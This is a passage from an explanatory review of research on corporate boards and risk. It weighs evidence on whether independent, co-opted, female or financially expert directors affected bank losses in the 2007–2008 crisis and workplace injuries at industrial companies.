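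Regression discontinuity uses a threshold in a rule. A bank with $10.1 billion of assets is much like one with $9.9 billion, except that the law requires only the larger one to have a risk committee. The researcher plots risk against size, fits a line on each side of the threshold, and looks for a jump where the two lines should meet. If the committee reduces risk, there should be a sudden drop at $10 billion, whereas a gradual decline with size would produce no jump.

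There are rarely enough companies right at the threshold, so Balasubramanyan and colleagues included banks with assets from $3 billion to $17 billion to study the risk committee requirement, and from $20 billion to $80 billion for the CRO requirement. A wide range gives more data but includes banks that are much less alike. Banks may also hold back their growth to stay under the threshold, which would make those just below it an unfair comparison. Balasubramanyan and colleagues found that neither requirement reduced risk, but that result applies only to banks near the threshold, and a CRO might still make a difference at a bank with $2 trillion in assets.

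Both methods help establish causes, but researchers still need an outcome to measure. Guo and Wang measure injuries and safety violations, while Balasubramanyan and colleagues measure tail risk and the daily volatility of share prices. A natural experiment can show convincingly that a rule reduced injuries without showing whether it reduced explosions.

### What disaster inquiries can show

Official inquiries study the disasters themselves. Investigators can read emails and board papers, interview directors and engineers, and work out who knew what and when. They may be able to identify where oversight broke down between warning and action, whereas a researcher with share prices can only see that one group of companies did worse than another. A single well-documented case can also disprove a sweeping claim, such as that an independent board is always sufficient.

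Accident inquiries examine only companies that failed. Suppose investigators look at ten explosions and find that eight of the companies had no engineer among their outside directors. If eight in ten of all companies in the industry also lack one, the finding is no evidence that the lack of an engineer contributes to explosions. If only three in ten lack one, companies without an engineer have about nine times the accident rate of the others. Investigators cannot tell which is the case unless they also look at companies that had no explosion. A review of ten major accidents for the UK nuclear regulator has the same limitation. Hindsight adds to the problem, because a warning that looks obvious after an explosion may have arrived among fifty similar ones that came to nothing.

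This may be why inquiries and statistical studies disagreed about the banking crisis. An OECD report in 2008 attributed the crisis to an important extent to weak corporate governance. Beltratti and Stulz compared banks that did well with banks that did badly and found no evidence for this. De Haan and Vlahu cite research by Renée Adams, who compared eight features of boards and pay at US financial companies and other companies and found that governance was not obviously worse at the financial companies. These comparisons are not conclusive either. Beltratti and Stulz used an index that gives higher scores to boards friendlier to shareholders, which is a poor test of whether directors understood the risks.

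Investigators can learn more by also studying firms that fared better. By January 2008, Citigroup had lost $18 billion on subprime mortgages and JP Morgan Chase $1.3 billion, according to company reports that Erkens and colleagues cite. In Switzerland, UBS had lost $13.5 billion and Credit Suisse $1 billion. Each pair had the same home regulator and faced the same housing market, so an investigator could ask what directors heard at the bank with smaller losses, whether it was lucky or wise, that directors at the other bank did not. Bank supervisors from several countries compared large firms in this way in 2008. Industrial accident investigators seldom can, because their work begins with an accident and gives them no reason to visit a refinery that ran safely.

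## Independent directors and bank losses in the crisis of 2007–2008

Banks with more independent directors came through the crisis of 2007–2008 in worse shape on average, the opposite of what we would expect if such directors held reckless managers back. *Why Bank Governance is Different* (Becht, Bolton and Röell, 2011) reviews the early research and reports that banks with less independent boards lost less. Researchers disagree about why, and some of the explanations don't fault independent directors.

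### What shareholders lost

Erkens and colleagues studied 296 listed banks, brokers and insurers in 30 countries, all with assets of more than $10 billion. Their shares lost 29% on average between January 2007 and September 2008. The researchers compared companies in the same country and line of business, and controlled for size, debt, returns in 2006 and the kinds of shareholder each company had. A share of independent directors ten percentage points higher was associated with a return about four percentage points lower. For two similar American banks with ten directors each, the estimate implies that shareholders lost about four percentage points more at a bank with nine independent directors than at one with eight.

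The effect is modest. The standard deviation of returns was 34 percentage points, and the model explained 17% of the variation with independence included and 16% without it.

Erkens and colleagues also used a blunt measure of independence. They counted any director who was not a full-time employee as independent, so the measure captured all outside directors. By this measure the average board was 82% independent.

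Beltratti and Stulz used a broader score. They took data from RiskMetrics, a firm that rated companies' governance, and built separate scores for the board, auditing, executive pay and takeover defences. Among their 98 banks, from 20 countries, those whose boards scored as friendlier to shareholders had worse returns in the crisis and in the month after Lehman Brothers went bankrupt, when the average bank in the sample lost 29% of its market value. Beltratti and Stulz add in the published version that these banks had not been less risky before the crisis.

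*Banks and the Global Credit Crisis*, Beltratti and Stulz's 2012 summary of that version, offers two readings. Either the conventional wisdom about good boards is wrong, or these banks had taken risks that the market rewarded until the risks went bad. The paper also found that a bank's finances in 2006 mattered more than its governance. Banks with more capital and more deposit funding lost less.

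### What taxpayers paid

The public has more reason to care which banks needed rescuing. In October 2008 the US government launched the Troubled Asset Relief Program (TARP), with up to $700 billion to buy or insure banks' assets. Adams (2009), in *Governance and the Financial Crisis*, looked at 93 large US banks that held about 69% of US commercial bank assets. By April 2009, 56 of them had received TARP money, and their boards were more independent than those of the other banks. Her data used a stricter definition of independence than Erkens and colleagues did, excluding former employees, managers' relatives and people with business ties to the bank.

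This comparison is rough. Adams left out four banks that had disappeared by 2009, including Downey Financial, which closed, and Franklin Bank, which failed, so some of the worst outcomes are missing. She also could not tell whether any of the remaining 33 banks had applied for money and received none. Larger banks tend to have more independent boards, and when she controlled for size, the difference was in the same direction but the statistical evidence for it was weaker.

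Minton, Taillard and Williamson also found that board independence was associated with a higher probability of receiving TARP funds. The most thorough evidence comes from a study of 262 large listed banks in 45 countries by Vallascas, Mollah and Keasey, *Does the Impact of Board Independence on Large Bank Risks Change* (2017). They counted directors as independent if the bank classified them that way under its own country's rules. Governments put capital into 54 of these banks between 2007 and 2009.

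The researchers measured board independence at the end of 2006 and examined which banks later needed public money. With a full set of controls, ten percentage points more independence was associated with about 48% higher odds of a rescue, but the link was not statistically significant with fewer controls. Independence was more consistently linked to the amount of public capital a bank needed. In a model that accounts for the many banks that needed none, ten points more independence was associated with an additional need of roughly 0.4 to 0.5% of the bank's assets. The result was similar for US banks alone.

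### Evidence in favour of independence

In *Committee Independence and Financial Institution Performance during the 2007–08 Credit Crunch* (2011), Yeh, Chung and Liu started with the 20 largest listed financial institutions in each of eight countries (the G7 and Australia) and recorded who sat on their board committees, using annual reports for 2005 to 2008. Over all four years, committee independence had no clear link with performance. But in 2007 and 2008, institutions with more independent audit and risk committees had higher share returns and profits. Compared with the two earlier years, ten points more independence on the audit committee went with a yearly share return about two percentage points higher. For the risk committee, the figure was 0.7 points. The independence of the committees that set pay and nominated directors made no detectable difference.

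The finding rests on small differences between institutions. On average, 97% of audit committee members and 90% of risk committee members were independent. In France, only about half were. Yeh and colleagues did not restrict their comparison to institutions in the same country, and French institutions had the worst average share returns of the eight countries in 2007–2008, so France could partly explain the result for share returns. It is less likely to explain the result for profits, because French profits held up better than most. They also measured committees and performance in the same year, so a bank in trouble could have changed its committees before the year ended.

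Their result doesn't contradict that of Erkens and colleagues. An audit committee may need only three or four people, so a bank can fill it with independent directors whether they make up half the board or nine-tenths of it. Independence may help on the committees that examine the accounts and the risks, while adding more independent directors to the rest of the board may not.

Vallascas and colleagues asked a different question, which was whether independent directors had learned from the crisis. Regulators had told bank boards to consider depositors and taxpayers as well as shareholders, and many directors had reputations to repair. The researchers followed their banks to 2014 using four measures of risk. Two were versions of tail risk, one was the volatility of the share price, and the last was the Z-score, which compares a bank's cushion against losses with how much its profits move about:

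Z = (return on assets + equity as a share of assets) / volatility of return on assets

A bank with a return on assets of 1%, equity of 7% of assets and volatility of 0.5% has a Z-score of (1 + 7) / 0.5 = 16. The higher the score, the further the bank is from insolvency.

Until 2009, banks did not become safer or riskier as their boards became more independent. After 2009, more independence went with lower risk on all four measures, but this change came from the 54 rescued banks. Among them, a share of independent directors ten percentage points higher went with an average loss on the worst 5% of trading days that was about 0.4 percentage points lower. That loss averaged 5% across all banks. Among the banks that were not rescued, the estimated difference was close to zero.

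Vallascas and colleagues think that independent directors of rescued banks became more careful because regulators and the press were watching them. That is plausible, but recovery from the crisis could also explain the result. The study's "before" period includes the crisis itself. Rescued banks with more independent boards had needed more public money, so they probably had more risk to shed as conditions returned to normal. Their risk could have fallen further even if their directors had done nothing unusual.

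The two groups also differ less in places than the conclusion implies. Among US banks, the estimate for those that took no public money had the same sign as the estimate for rescued banks and was more than half as large, but there were so few unrescued banks that it was too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

### Risk-shifting

One explanation for the losses is that independent directors approved gambles because their job was to serve shareholders. Suppose a bank has assets of 100 and equity of 5, so it owes creditors 95. It can take a gamble with a 98% chance of gaining 1 and a 2% chance of losing 60.

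| | Gamble pays off (98%) | Gamble fails (2%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shareholders | +1 | −5 | +0.88 |
| Creditors and insurers | 0 | −55 | −1.10 |
| Everyone together | +1 | −60 | −0.22 |

The gamble destroys value, but a board loyal to shareholders approves it, even if the directors are careful and know the odds exactly.

In a good year the gamble adds 1 to equity of 5, a return of 20%. A bank that takes the gamble every year and pays out the gains has about an 82% chance (0.98^10) of going ten years without a loss. During those years its directors look shrewd, and directors at a rival that refuses the gamble have to explain why their bank's returns are 20 percentage points lower.

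Extra equity moves some of the loss from creditors to shareholders, but it would not change a shareholder-minded director's vote until equity reached 49, which is almost half of the bank's assets and far more than banks hold. If equity is E, shareholders gain 0.98 − 0.02 × E on average from the gamble, as long as E is below 60. With equity of 10, they still gain 0.78.

Risk-shifting undermines the premise that owners want about as much risk as is safe for everyone else. The premise that managers left to themselves take more risk than owners want may also be backwards, if an independent board pushes a cautious chief executive into the gamble.

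Erkens and colleagues found that companies with more institutional ownership, by investors such as pension and mutual funds, took more risk before the crisis, as measured by expected default frequency at the end of 2006, and lost more during it. Institutional ownership ten percentage points higher went with a default probability about 14% higher (for example, about 0.046% instead of 0.040%). They found no such link for independent directors and concluded that these directors had not encouraged more risk before the crisis.

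Their estimate for directors is too imprecise to be reassuring, though. It is consistent with a default probability anywhere from about 13% lower to 28% higher when independence is ten points higher, and the figure for institutional investors lies well inside that range. The measure is also doubtful, because almost every large bank looked safe in December 2006. Minton and colleagues found that US banks with more independent boards looked less risky to the market before the crisis, which is evidence against risk-shifting by directors unless the market was misjudging the risk.

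Vallascas and colleagues provide some evidence that risk-shifting contributed to the rescues. They estimated the fair price in 2006 of the government guarantee on each bank's debts, which rises with the bank's debt and the riskiness of its assets. Banks with more valuable guarantees later needed more public money, except in the US sample, where there was no clear link. But the link between independence and public money remained after the researchers controlled for the guarantee's value, so if independent directors made rescues more likely, they probably did so in some other way as well.

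### Raising capital at shareholders' expense

Erkens and colleagues prefer an explanation more favorable to independent directors. They think these directors pressed managers to sell new shares during the crisis, which protected lenders at existing shareholders' expense.

Companies with more independent boards raised more capital. The companies that raised capital raised an average of about 2% of their assets. The link with independence remained after the researchers controlled for each company's reported losses, so the directors were not simply replacing the amounts written off. When the researchers excluded the 57 companies that had raised capital, the estimated effect of a ten-point increase in independence on returns shrank from −4 percentage points to about −1 and was no longer distinguishable from zero. The effect of institutional ownership hardly changed, so the smaller sample was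 still large enough to reveal some effects.

By September 2008, about 2% of the companies that raised capital had left the stock exchange, compared with 11% of a matched group with similar losses that had not. A company may leave because another buys it, so delisting is only a rough measure of failure. Later share returns were about the same in both groups.

If this explanation is right, it supports the premise that independent directors are willing and able to make managers reduce risk. It also weakens the risk-shifting argument, since these directors accepted a measure that benefited creditors at shareholders' expense. An emergency sale of shares also fits an earlier suggestion by the economists Benjamin Hermalin and Michael Weisbach, which Erkens and colleagues cite, that independence matters little from day to day but is valuable in rare decisions or emergencies.

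The first problem with this account is that banks raise capital because they need it, so dropping the 57 companies removes many of those with the largest capital shortfalls. If companies with more independent boards had bought worse assets, they would have had to raise more capital, and the link between independence and returns would shrink in the same way once the 57 were dropped. Controlling for reported losses only partly solves this problem, because companies have some freedom over when to report them. In the first quarter of 2008, for example, Lehman Brothers wrote down its commercial mortgages by 3%, while an index of bonds backed by such mortgages fell by 10%.

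The other problem is that banks with more independent boards received more public money, as Vallascas and colleagues found. If independent directors had repaired their banks early with private capital, the banks should have needed less. Both results can be true, since most of the large rescues came just after the period that Erkens and colleagues studied, and a bank could raise private capital in the spring and still run out by the autumn. But the simplest explanation for both is that banks with more independent boards had larger capital shortfalls. Their directors may have been quicker to raise capital, but they had not prevented the shortfalls.

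By the time these boards sold shares, the losses were public. An independent director who insisted on new capital in 2008 was willing to act on a well-publicized warning, but that is weak evidence that the same director would have seen the danger in 2005, or stopped a profitable business because of it.

### Reverse causation

Bank losses in 2007 and 2008 can't have affected who sat on boards in 2006, but a third factor could have influenced both. Large, complicated banks may have appointed more independent directors and also bought more mortgage securities. Erkens and colleagues controlled for company size, and then for the number of directors as another sign of complexity, and their estimate barely changed.

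None of the studies could control for the most important factor, each bank's exposure to subprime loans (mortgages to borrowers with poor credit). Beltratti and Stulz wanted to include banks' holdings of these loans but found no public data on them, or on banks' exposure to the off-balance-sheet vehicles that many had used to hold such assets. If these exposures were larger at banks with independent boards, for whatever reason, the resulting losses would be wrongly attributed to the boards in these studies.

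After the crisis, reverse causation becomes a serious worry because a rescue is likely to change a bank's board. Supervisors can demand new directors, and cautious people may refuse to join a bank that still looks dangerous. In that case, falling risk would attract independent directors. Vallascas and colleagues tried several remedies, including using the board from two years earlier to predict risk and applying Wintoki and colleagues' method, which relies on a bank's older history.

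They also looked for outside influences on board independence that should not affect risk directly. They used how many newspapers people in the country read, on the theory that a vigorous press does some of the monitoring that independent directors would otherwise do, and the typical independence of boards in countries with similar legal traditions and banking systems of similar size. With these two variables, the result held for three of the four risk measures, but not for the Z-score. The newspaper measure is ingenious but questionable, since a vigorous press might make bankers more careful whatever their boards look like.

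If reverse causation affects the results, the studies do not test any of the premises of the case for independence, and independent directors could be better or worse at overseeing risk than they appear.

### Bad luck

Beltratti and Stulz think the crisis was a shock that people did not foresee. Investors in 2006 liked banks that, for instance, were successful at turning loans into securities, and nobody expected that business to be a weakness. That would explain why the banks the stock market favoured most in 2006 did worst in the crisis. On this view, boards that listened to shareholders did what sensible investors wanted and were unlucky.

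This explanation concerns whether independent directors can see the risk. If nobody could see it, the crisis was a poor test of boards, because directors of every kind would have failed. Adams defends directors on similar grounds, arguing that few academics, regulators or analysts predicted the crisis, so it seems unreasonable to expect directors, who are generally not experts on the economy, to have done so. She adds that directors may approve transactions they do not fully understand because they assume regulators would catch any problem.

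But some people saw that the boom depended on easy borrowing. In July 2007 Charles Prince, the chief executive of Citigroup, said that things would be complicated when the music stopped, but that while it played "you've got to get up and dance". He knew of the risk, though perhaps not how large it was, and a board could have asked him what the bank would do when borrowing became difficult. The smaller subprime losses at JP Morgan Chase and Credit Suisse also make it harder to believe that every large bank was equally helpless.

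Adams argues that independent directors in particular could not see the risk, because conflict-of-interest rules tend to exclude people who understand securitisation. This would fit the results on public money even if no director wanted to gamble. She suggests that the American reforms of 2002 and 2003 may have made bank boards worse by putting so much weight on independence. But her data show only that the banks that took public money had more independent boards, and do not measure what their directors knew.

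Luck could also explain why the studies agree. Erkens and colleagues, Beltratti and Stulz, Adams, and Vallascas and colleagues all studied the same crisis and many of the same banks. If independent boards happened to be more common at banks that had moved into mortgage securities, all four studies would find that independence was associated with worse results. A crisis that started elsewhere might show the reverse.

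## Independent directors and safety in industrial companies

Workers are injured every year, so the evidence from industry does not depend on a single crisis. Between 1996 and 2008, the period Guo and Wang studied, American private-sector workers suffered about 4.9 million non-fatal and more than 5,700 fatal injuries a year. The findings are more favorable to independent directors than those from banking. However, one group of researchers found the opposite, and nearly all the evidence concerns everyday injuries rather than catastrophes such as explosions.

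### Injuries after the 2003 rules

Guo and Wang's difference-in-differences study compared companies that the 2003 listing rules forced to appoint a majority of independent directors with companies that already had one. The 88 affected companies ran nearly 1,600 workplaces and the other 289 ran more than 4,100, with almost 35,000 yearly records in total. Guo and Wang report on the CLS Blue Sky Blog that injury rates at the affected companies' workplaces fell by 9% of the sample average relative to the other group. The chance that a workplace violated an OSHA standard fell by 17% of its average. If the average was eight injuries per 100 workers a year, a site with 500 workers would have about 40, and the change would prevent three or four of them.

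Guo and Wang assume that some level of safety spending is best for shareholders. Managers may spend too little, for example to raise this year's profit, or too much, for example to keep the workforce happy. Independent directors depend on shareholders' approval for their careers more than other directors do, so they have more reason to correct managers. If managers had been overspending, independent directors would have cut the safety budget, so the theory does not predict that injuries will fall. The fall in injuries suggests that underspending was more common.

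The affected companies increased their safety spending relative to both assets and sales, and became more likely to include safety targets in the chief executive's pay contract. Companies that had to make their audit committees fully independent also improved substantially, which is similar to Yeh and colleagues' finding that audit committee independence helped banks.

Injuries fell more at companies with a higher risk of labour lawsuits and at those with closer media coverage. Guo and Wang take this as a sign that directors were protecting their reputations. The effect was smaller at companies with strong unions or tough competition, which they think already limit skimping on safety.

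The safety gains were concentrated at companies where long-term, employee-friendly institutional investors held above-median stakes, so independent directors seem to have improved safety mainly where the largest shareholders wanted it. Zhang (2025), in *Essays on Corporate Social Responsibility*, provides related evidence that companies have more injuries when their shareholders are distracted, especially if their governance is weak, and attributes this to lower safety spending and heavier workloads.

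One reason for caution about the 9% is that the affected companies were much more dangerous to begin with. In 2000 and 2001 they had nearly 4.4 more cases per 100 workers a year than the others, according to Safety+Health. Reported injury rates were falling across American industry, and if they fell by the same percentage everywhere, the more dangerous group would show a larger absolute fall. Suppose the rate dropped by a fifth in both groups, from 12.4 to 9.9 at the affected companies and from 8 to 6.4 at the others. The affected companies would then have improved by about 0.9 more, or roughly a tenth of the average, even if their new directors had done nothing. If this were the explanation, the gap between the groups would already have been narrowing before 2003, so the finding depends on the gap having held steady until then.

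The other reason is that companies may have reported fewer injuries without having fewer. If the chief executive's bonus depends on the injury rate, managers have a motive to discourage a worker from reporting a sprained wrist. Lloyd's Register Foundation's *The role of leadership and governance in occupational safety and health* (2026), a review by the research institute RAND Europe, cites evidence that bonuses tied to injury counts can encourage underreporting. The fall in violations is some reassurance, since inspectors record those. But OSHA chose many of the sites it inspected in those years because they had reported high injury rates, so a site that reported fewer injuries could expect fewer inspections.

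### The opposite result

*Workplace Safety Incentives, Board Risk Oversight, and Employee Safety*, a paper presented at an accounting conference in January 2022, used the reforms of the same period and reached the opposite conclusion. It found that companies that moved to independent boards had more injuries afterward and became less likely to include safety targets in executives' pay. The researchers had thought the effect could go either way, since outside directors might stop managers from cutting safety to raise short-term profit, or might press them for short-term profit themselves.

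The disagreement could come from how the two studies define the affected companies. Guo and Wang's group consists of companies that lacked an independent majority when the stock exchanges began requiring one. The conference paper treats the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 as the outside event. That law required independent audit committees but not majority-independent boards, so companies that gained an independent majority were probably responding to the exchanges' rules.

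If the conference paper also counted companies that changed their boards by choice, its group may have included companies in trouble. Wintoki and colleagues found that companies tend to add outside directors after poor profits. These companies might well cut their safety budgets at the same time, and injuries would then rise along with board independence even if the directors did not cause the increase. The abstract does not define the group clearly enough to tell whether it included such companies. It also gives no sample size, years or control variables, while Guo and Wang report their sample size and a clear comparison group.

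The same data could give opposite answers depending on whether researchers compare absolute or percentage changes in injury rates. For example, if injuries per 100 workers fell from 12.4 to 10.2 at affected companies and from 8 to 6.4 at the others, the affected companies would have improved by 0.6 more in absolute terms but less in percentage terms (18% against 20%). There is no evidence that this explains the conflicting findings, but the large initial gap between the groups makes it possible.

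The contradiction over pay should be easier to resolve, because listed companies have to describe executives' pay in their annual filings. Someone could count the safety targets in the affected companies' filings. For now the two studies agree only that such targets seem to help. The conference paper found fewer injuries where executives' pay included safety targets, and more where bonuses depended heavily on performance or where executives' shares and options gained value from a volatile share price.

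Evidence from Australia is closer to Guo and Wang's. *Strengthening the priority of WHS for business leaders* (Bentley, Farr-Warton and colleagues, 2024) examines work health and safety (WHS) at the 200 largest companies on the Australian stock exchange from 2009 to 2021. Companies with a higher share of independent directors showed more commitment to safety and had better outcomes, as did companies that tied executives' pay to safety. But this part of the research had no natural experiment, so the link may arise because well-run companies have both safe workplaces and independent boards. Bentley and colleagues call their work exploratory.

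Guo and Wang's result deserves more weight than the conference paper's because its design is clearer. The 2003 rules probably reduced reported injuries at companies with patient shareholders. At other companies, the evidence does not establish whether the rules raised or lowered reported injuries.

### Directors who owe their seats to the chief executive

Guo and Wang's explanation assumes that directors care more about shareholders than about the chief executive. There is an obvious reason to doubt this of co-opted directors, who joined after the chief executive took office. In *Fiduciary duty or loyalty?*, Zaman, Atawnah and colleagues (2021) compared co-option at 696 listed US companies with the penalties those companies paid from 2001 to 2015 for breaking laws, including those on workplace safety and price-fixing. On average, 44% of a company's directors were co-opted, and most of those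 counted as independent.

Companies with more co-opted boards paid more in penalties the following year. Zaman and colleagues estimate that 30 percentage points more co-option was associated with a 4.3% rise in misconduct, or $323,000 in extra fines. These figures seem to be mistaken, because the 4.3% is the change in the logarithm of penalties divided by the average logarithm. Interpreted in the usual way, the estimate implies penalties about 30% higher. That figure is also unreliable, because at least a quarter of the yearly records show no fine, so the model mixes the chance of a fine with its size.

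Zaman and colleagues' division of independent directors by when they joined matters more for the debate over independence. Companies with more independent directors who had joined under the current chief executive paid higher penalties, while companies with more who had joined earlier paid lower ones. A study that counts both groups together may find little effect because the two partly cancel out. Zaman and colleagues suggest that this is why earlier research on independence and misconduct had such mixed results.

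The link with co-option was strongest for workplace and environmental violations. It was weaker for violations that harm society at large, a category that includes bribery as well as industrial accidents that injure outsiders. Zaman and colleagues think that co-opted boards tolerate the kinds of violation that cost a company least when it gets caught. Alternatively, fines for workplace and environmental violations may be more common, which would produce a larger estimate in this type of model.

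They also used the sudden deaths of chief executives as a natural experiment. When a new chief executive arrives, nobody already on the board counts as co-opted, so the measure of co-option drops immediately, for a reason unrelated to the company's conduct. The results were consistent with their main finding. But the new chief executive might be more careful than the last one, whatever the board does.

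Co-opted directors seem to care less about employees' interests in other ways. Nishikawa, Hashemi Joo and Okafor (2022), in *Board co-option and employee welfare*, found that American companies with more co-opted directors were less committed to their employees' well-being. Joo, Lawrence and colleagues (2025) have since studied safety itself in *Board Co-Option and Workplace Safety*.

### Women directors and power on the board

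A director can be independent but have little influence. Research on women directors is relevant here because it distinguishes having a seat from having power. Roddel (2025), in *Corporate boards with more women in positions of power*, describes a study by Yoonseock Son, Kaitlin Wowak and Corinne Post of 266 American companies from 2002 to 2011, with 1,442 yearly records. Companies with more women on the board later had fewer workplace injuries, and the effect was considerably larger when those women held powerful positions on key committees.

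Son, Wowak and Post suggest that women directors tend to consider more of the people a decision affects, are more averse to risk and care more about following regulations. They expect directors in powerful posts to feel freer to speak up and to be better able to get safety onto the agenda. They found the same pattern for directors from ethnic minorities, and the two effects reinforced each other.

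Companies do not choose their women directors at random, and a board that gives them important committee seats may be better run in other respects. Two other studies make the finding a little more credible. In Zaman and colleagues' data, a share of women ten percentage points higher was associated with lower penalties, and the reduction was slightly larger than the increase associated with 30 extra points of co-option. Chen, Ofosu and colleagues, in *Do Women Executives Make Workplaces Safer?*, found fewer safety violations at companies with more women among the top managers, particularly if the board also had more women. Lighter workloads for employees explained part of the difference.

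Neither study solves the selection problem, but studying rules that require companies to appoint women might. The RAND Europe review cites a 2024 comparison of 48 countries, which found that the effect of such quotas on workplace safety varied with a country's legal system and the presence of unions. The benefit would probably vary less if it came only from women directors' own attitudes.

The result on committee posts matters most for the argument about independence. Rules can require a company to appoint independent directors, and listing rules reserve certain committees for them, but the board can still leave the important decisions to someone else.

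### Independence and misconduct in general

An attentive board might prevent misconduct as well as injuries. The meta-analysis *Board Independence and Corporate Misconduct* (Neville, Byron and colleagues, 2019) combined the results of 135 studies from more than 20 countries. On average, companies with more independent boards had less misconduct, and the link was stronger in less corrupt countries.

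White's *Study*, a Lehigh University article on the same research, puts the number of companies at nearly 80,000 and reports that having an independent audit committee had the strongest link to misconduct, a link that held regardless of a country's level of corruption. The links were weaker for the independence of the whole board and for having a chair who was not the chief executive. The association between independence and misconduct was about twice as large as the one earlier researchers had found between independence and financial performance, but that earlier figure was easy to exceed, since Wintoki and colleagues found no effect on profits.

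The researchers define misconduct broadly, as anything that deceives or swindles investors or others with a stake in the company, including breaches of regulations and acts that are legal but widely thought wrong. But Zaman and colleagues note that much research on misconduct has concentrated on financial misreporting. Given that focus, it is unsurprising that independence matters most on the audit committee, which has less obvious influence over equipment safety.

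Combining 135 studies makes the average more precise, but no better as evidence of cause and effect. The combined result exaggerates what independent directors achieve if honest managers prefer them, and understates it if companies add them after a scandal. Vigilant boards may also look worse than they are because they uncover more misconduct.

The result still tempers the pessimism that the bank studies might encourage, because it suggests that independent directors are not useless in general. They seem most effective against conduct that auditors, lawyers and regulators have already defined as wrong, where a director needs integrity more than technical knowledge. A decision to run an ageing plant for another year is seldom a case of that kind.

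### How much the research can bear

The RAND Europe review shows that little of the research on safety and leadership can establish causes. Its researchers did the review for an international committee writing a standard on leadership in occupational safety. They screened 1,061 publications from 2015 to 2025, read 144 in full and included 80.

| Type of evidence | Studies |
|---|---|
| Randomised trials or meta-analyses | 1 |
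| Systematic or high-quality reviews | 6 |
| Large studies across many sites, or comparative studies | 36 |
| Small or single-site studies | 27 |
| Descriptive or self-reported studies | 10 |

More than half of the studies fall in the top three rows, but the ranking reflects only study design, and the researchers did not assess how well each study was carried out. They also warn that most of the evidence is correlational and comes disproportionately from large companies in rich countries.

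The only randomised trial tested training in safety leadership for small-business owners and senior managers. It improved companies' written policies, but a year later employees reported no measurable difference in leadership or in how seriously the workplace took safety. The researchers thought a year might have been too short. The result is still a reason to doubt studies that measure a company's commitment to safety by what it writes down, especially those based on corporate reports.

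One of the large studies of executive power, an analysis of about 32,000 American workplace records from 2002 to 2011, found higher injury rates at companies run by their founders or owners. Rates were lower where the chief executive's power came from formal position and where pay depended on injury figures. This is another reason not to assume that weakening the chief executive always makes workers safer. However, as with most of the 80 studies, the results may instead reflect safer companies choosing a particular kind of leader or pay contract.

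The review is a poor test of board independence because its researchers searched mainly for work on senior managers. Ebbevi, Von Thiele Schwarz and colleagues (2021), in *Boards of directors' influences on occupational health and safety*, looked specifically at boards and reported a "total lack of research" on the basic mechanics of how boards affect safety. Guo and Wang's work on spending and pay has since filled part of that gap, but the dispute over pay targets makes even those findings uncertain. None of these data show what directors asked for, which figures they received or whether they ever overruled a manager.

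### Do fewer injuries mean fewer explosions?

A company that spends more on safety may repair both the stairs that workers fall on and the pipes that could cause an explosion. Directors who worry about their reputations also have reason to fear an explosion, because it would bring far more publicity than a rise in the injury rate. That risk grows with the number of plants. If each plant has a 1-in-1,000 chance of a major explosion every year, a director who serves for ten years has about a 1% chance of seeing one at a company with one plant and about a 39% chance at a company with 50.

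The mechanisms Guo and Wang found give less reason for optimism. Safety targets in pay contracts usually rely on something managers can count each year, and explosions are too rare for that. If the safety budget is limited, an injury target could draw money away from inspecting pipes. Independent directors also improved safety mainly where large shareholders valued it. Shareholders pay for frequent injuries through insurance, lost working time and lawsuits, but they do not bear the whole cost of an explosion.

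Injury rates are a poor guide to rarer harm. Hallowell and colleagues found no discernible link between injury rates and deaths, and the BP refinery panel found that low injury rates had hidden the danger of a major accident. In *What Directors Get Wrong About Workplace Safety*, an article for NACD, an association of company directors, Martin (2026) notes that the American workplace fatality rate has been essentially flat despite a decade of safety efforts. She also cites the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig, which had gone seven years without an injury serious enough to keep anyone off work when it exploded in the Gulf of Mexico in 2010, killing 11 workers.

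## Financial expertise on bank boards

An independent director can want a safe company without understanding its dangers. After the crisis of 2007–2008, many reformers thought this was the problem with bank boards, where few outside directors had ever worked in a bank, and called for more directors with financial expertise. Expertise should help directors understand a warning, but it doesn't determine how they respond. American banks with more financial experts among their independent directors took more risk before the crisis and lost more during it. In Germany and Spain, however, banks with less qualified boards or chairs did worse.

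### What counts as expertise

Accounting expertise is knowing how to prepare or audit accounts. Finance expertise is knowing how to raise and invest money and how to value securities. Banking expertise comes from working in a bank, and risk expertise comes from managing or supervising risk. The four overlap, but they lead to different questions. Suppose a bank in 2006 holds $5 billion of bonds backed by subprime mortgages. An accountant on the board might ask whether the bank has valued the bonds as accounting rules require, and an investor might ask whether they pay enough to justify their price. A former mortgage lender might ask who checked the borrowers' incomes. A former head of risk might ask how much the bank would lose if house prices fell by 20%, and whether it would survive.

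Researchers can't observe this knowledge, so they infer it from people's careers and degrees, and their criteria differ. Most combine accounting, finance and banking into a single measure. None of the studies below isolates risk expertise, so a former trader and the former head of risk at the same bank would be classified the same way.

### Financial experts at American banks

The best-known evidence against expertise comes from Minton, Taillard and Williamson (2014), in *Financial Expertise of the Board, Risk Taking, and Performance*. They found that US banks with more financial experts among their independent directors took more risk and performed slightly better before the crisis, but performed much worse during it.

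Their working paper, *Do Independence and Financial Expertise of the Board Matter for Risk Taking* (2010), contains the detail. It covers between 193 and 322 banks a year from 2003 to 2008, all with more than $1 billion of assets. The researchers counted an independent director as an expert if he or she worked, or had worked before retiring, in any of these roles:

- at a bank or other financial company
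- in a finance job elsewhere, such as chief financial officer, treasurer or accountant
- as an academic in finance, accounting, economics or business
- as a professional investor

On average, about a quarter of independent directors were financial experts, and more than a fifth of banks had none. Only 18% of the experts were bankers. Another 38% were executives of financial companies other than banks, and 31% held finance jobs in other industries.

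JP Morgan Chase had two financial experts among its 12 independent directors in 2006, the former head of a pension company and the head of a family investment firm. The others included two property developers, the president of a natural history museum and the head of a restaurant company. The bank was among the big banks that lost least on subprime mortgages. One bank is weak evidence, but it counts against the view that a lack of financiers on boards caused the crisis.

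Among the larger half of banks, a ten-point increase in the percentage of independent directors who were financial experts was associated with a stock return about 4.8 percentage points lower over 2007 and 2008. On a board with 12 independent directors, replacing one non-expert with an expert raises that percentage by about eight points, so the estimate implies a return about four points lower. The average return in the full sample was −40%. Controlling for property lending, mortgage securities and deposits reduced the estimate for larger banks only to 3.8 points. Across all banks, the link was weaker and disappeared with these controls.

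The evidence on risk before the crisis is thinner. At larger banks, a ten-point higher share of financial experts went with daily share-price volatility only about 0.03 percentage points higher, against an average of about 1.6% for all banks. That difference of about 2% looks too small to explain the later losses, unless share prices in calm markets did not reflect most of the risk. Larger banks with more experts also had slightly less Tier 1 capital, the core shareholders' money that regulators count as a cushion against losses. They did not have more property loans, although property was at the centre of the crisis. Minton and colleagues suggest that boards have more say over how a bank funds itself than over which loans it makes.

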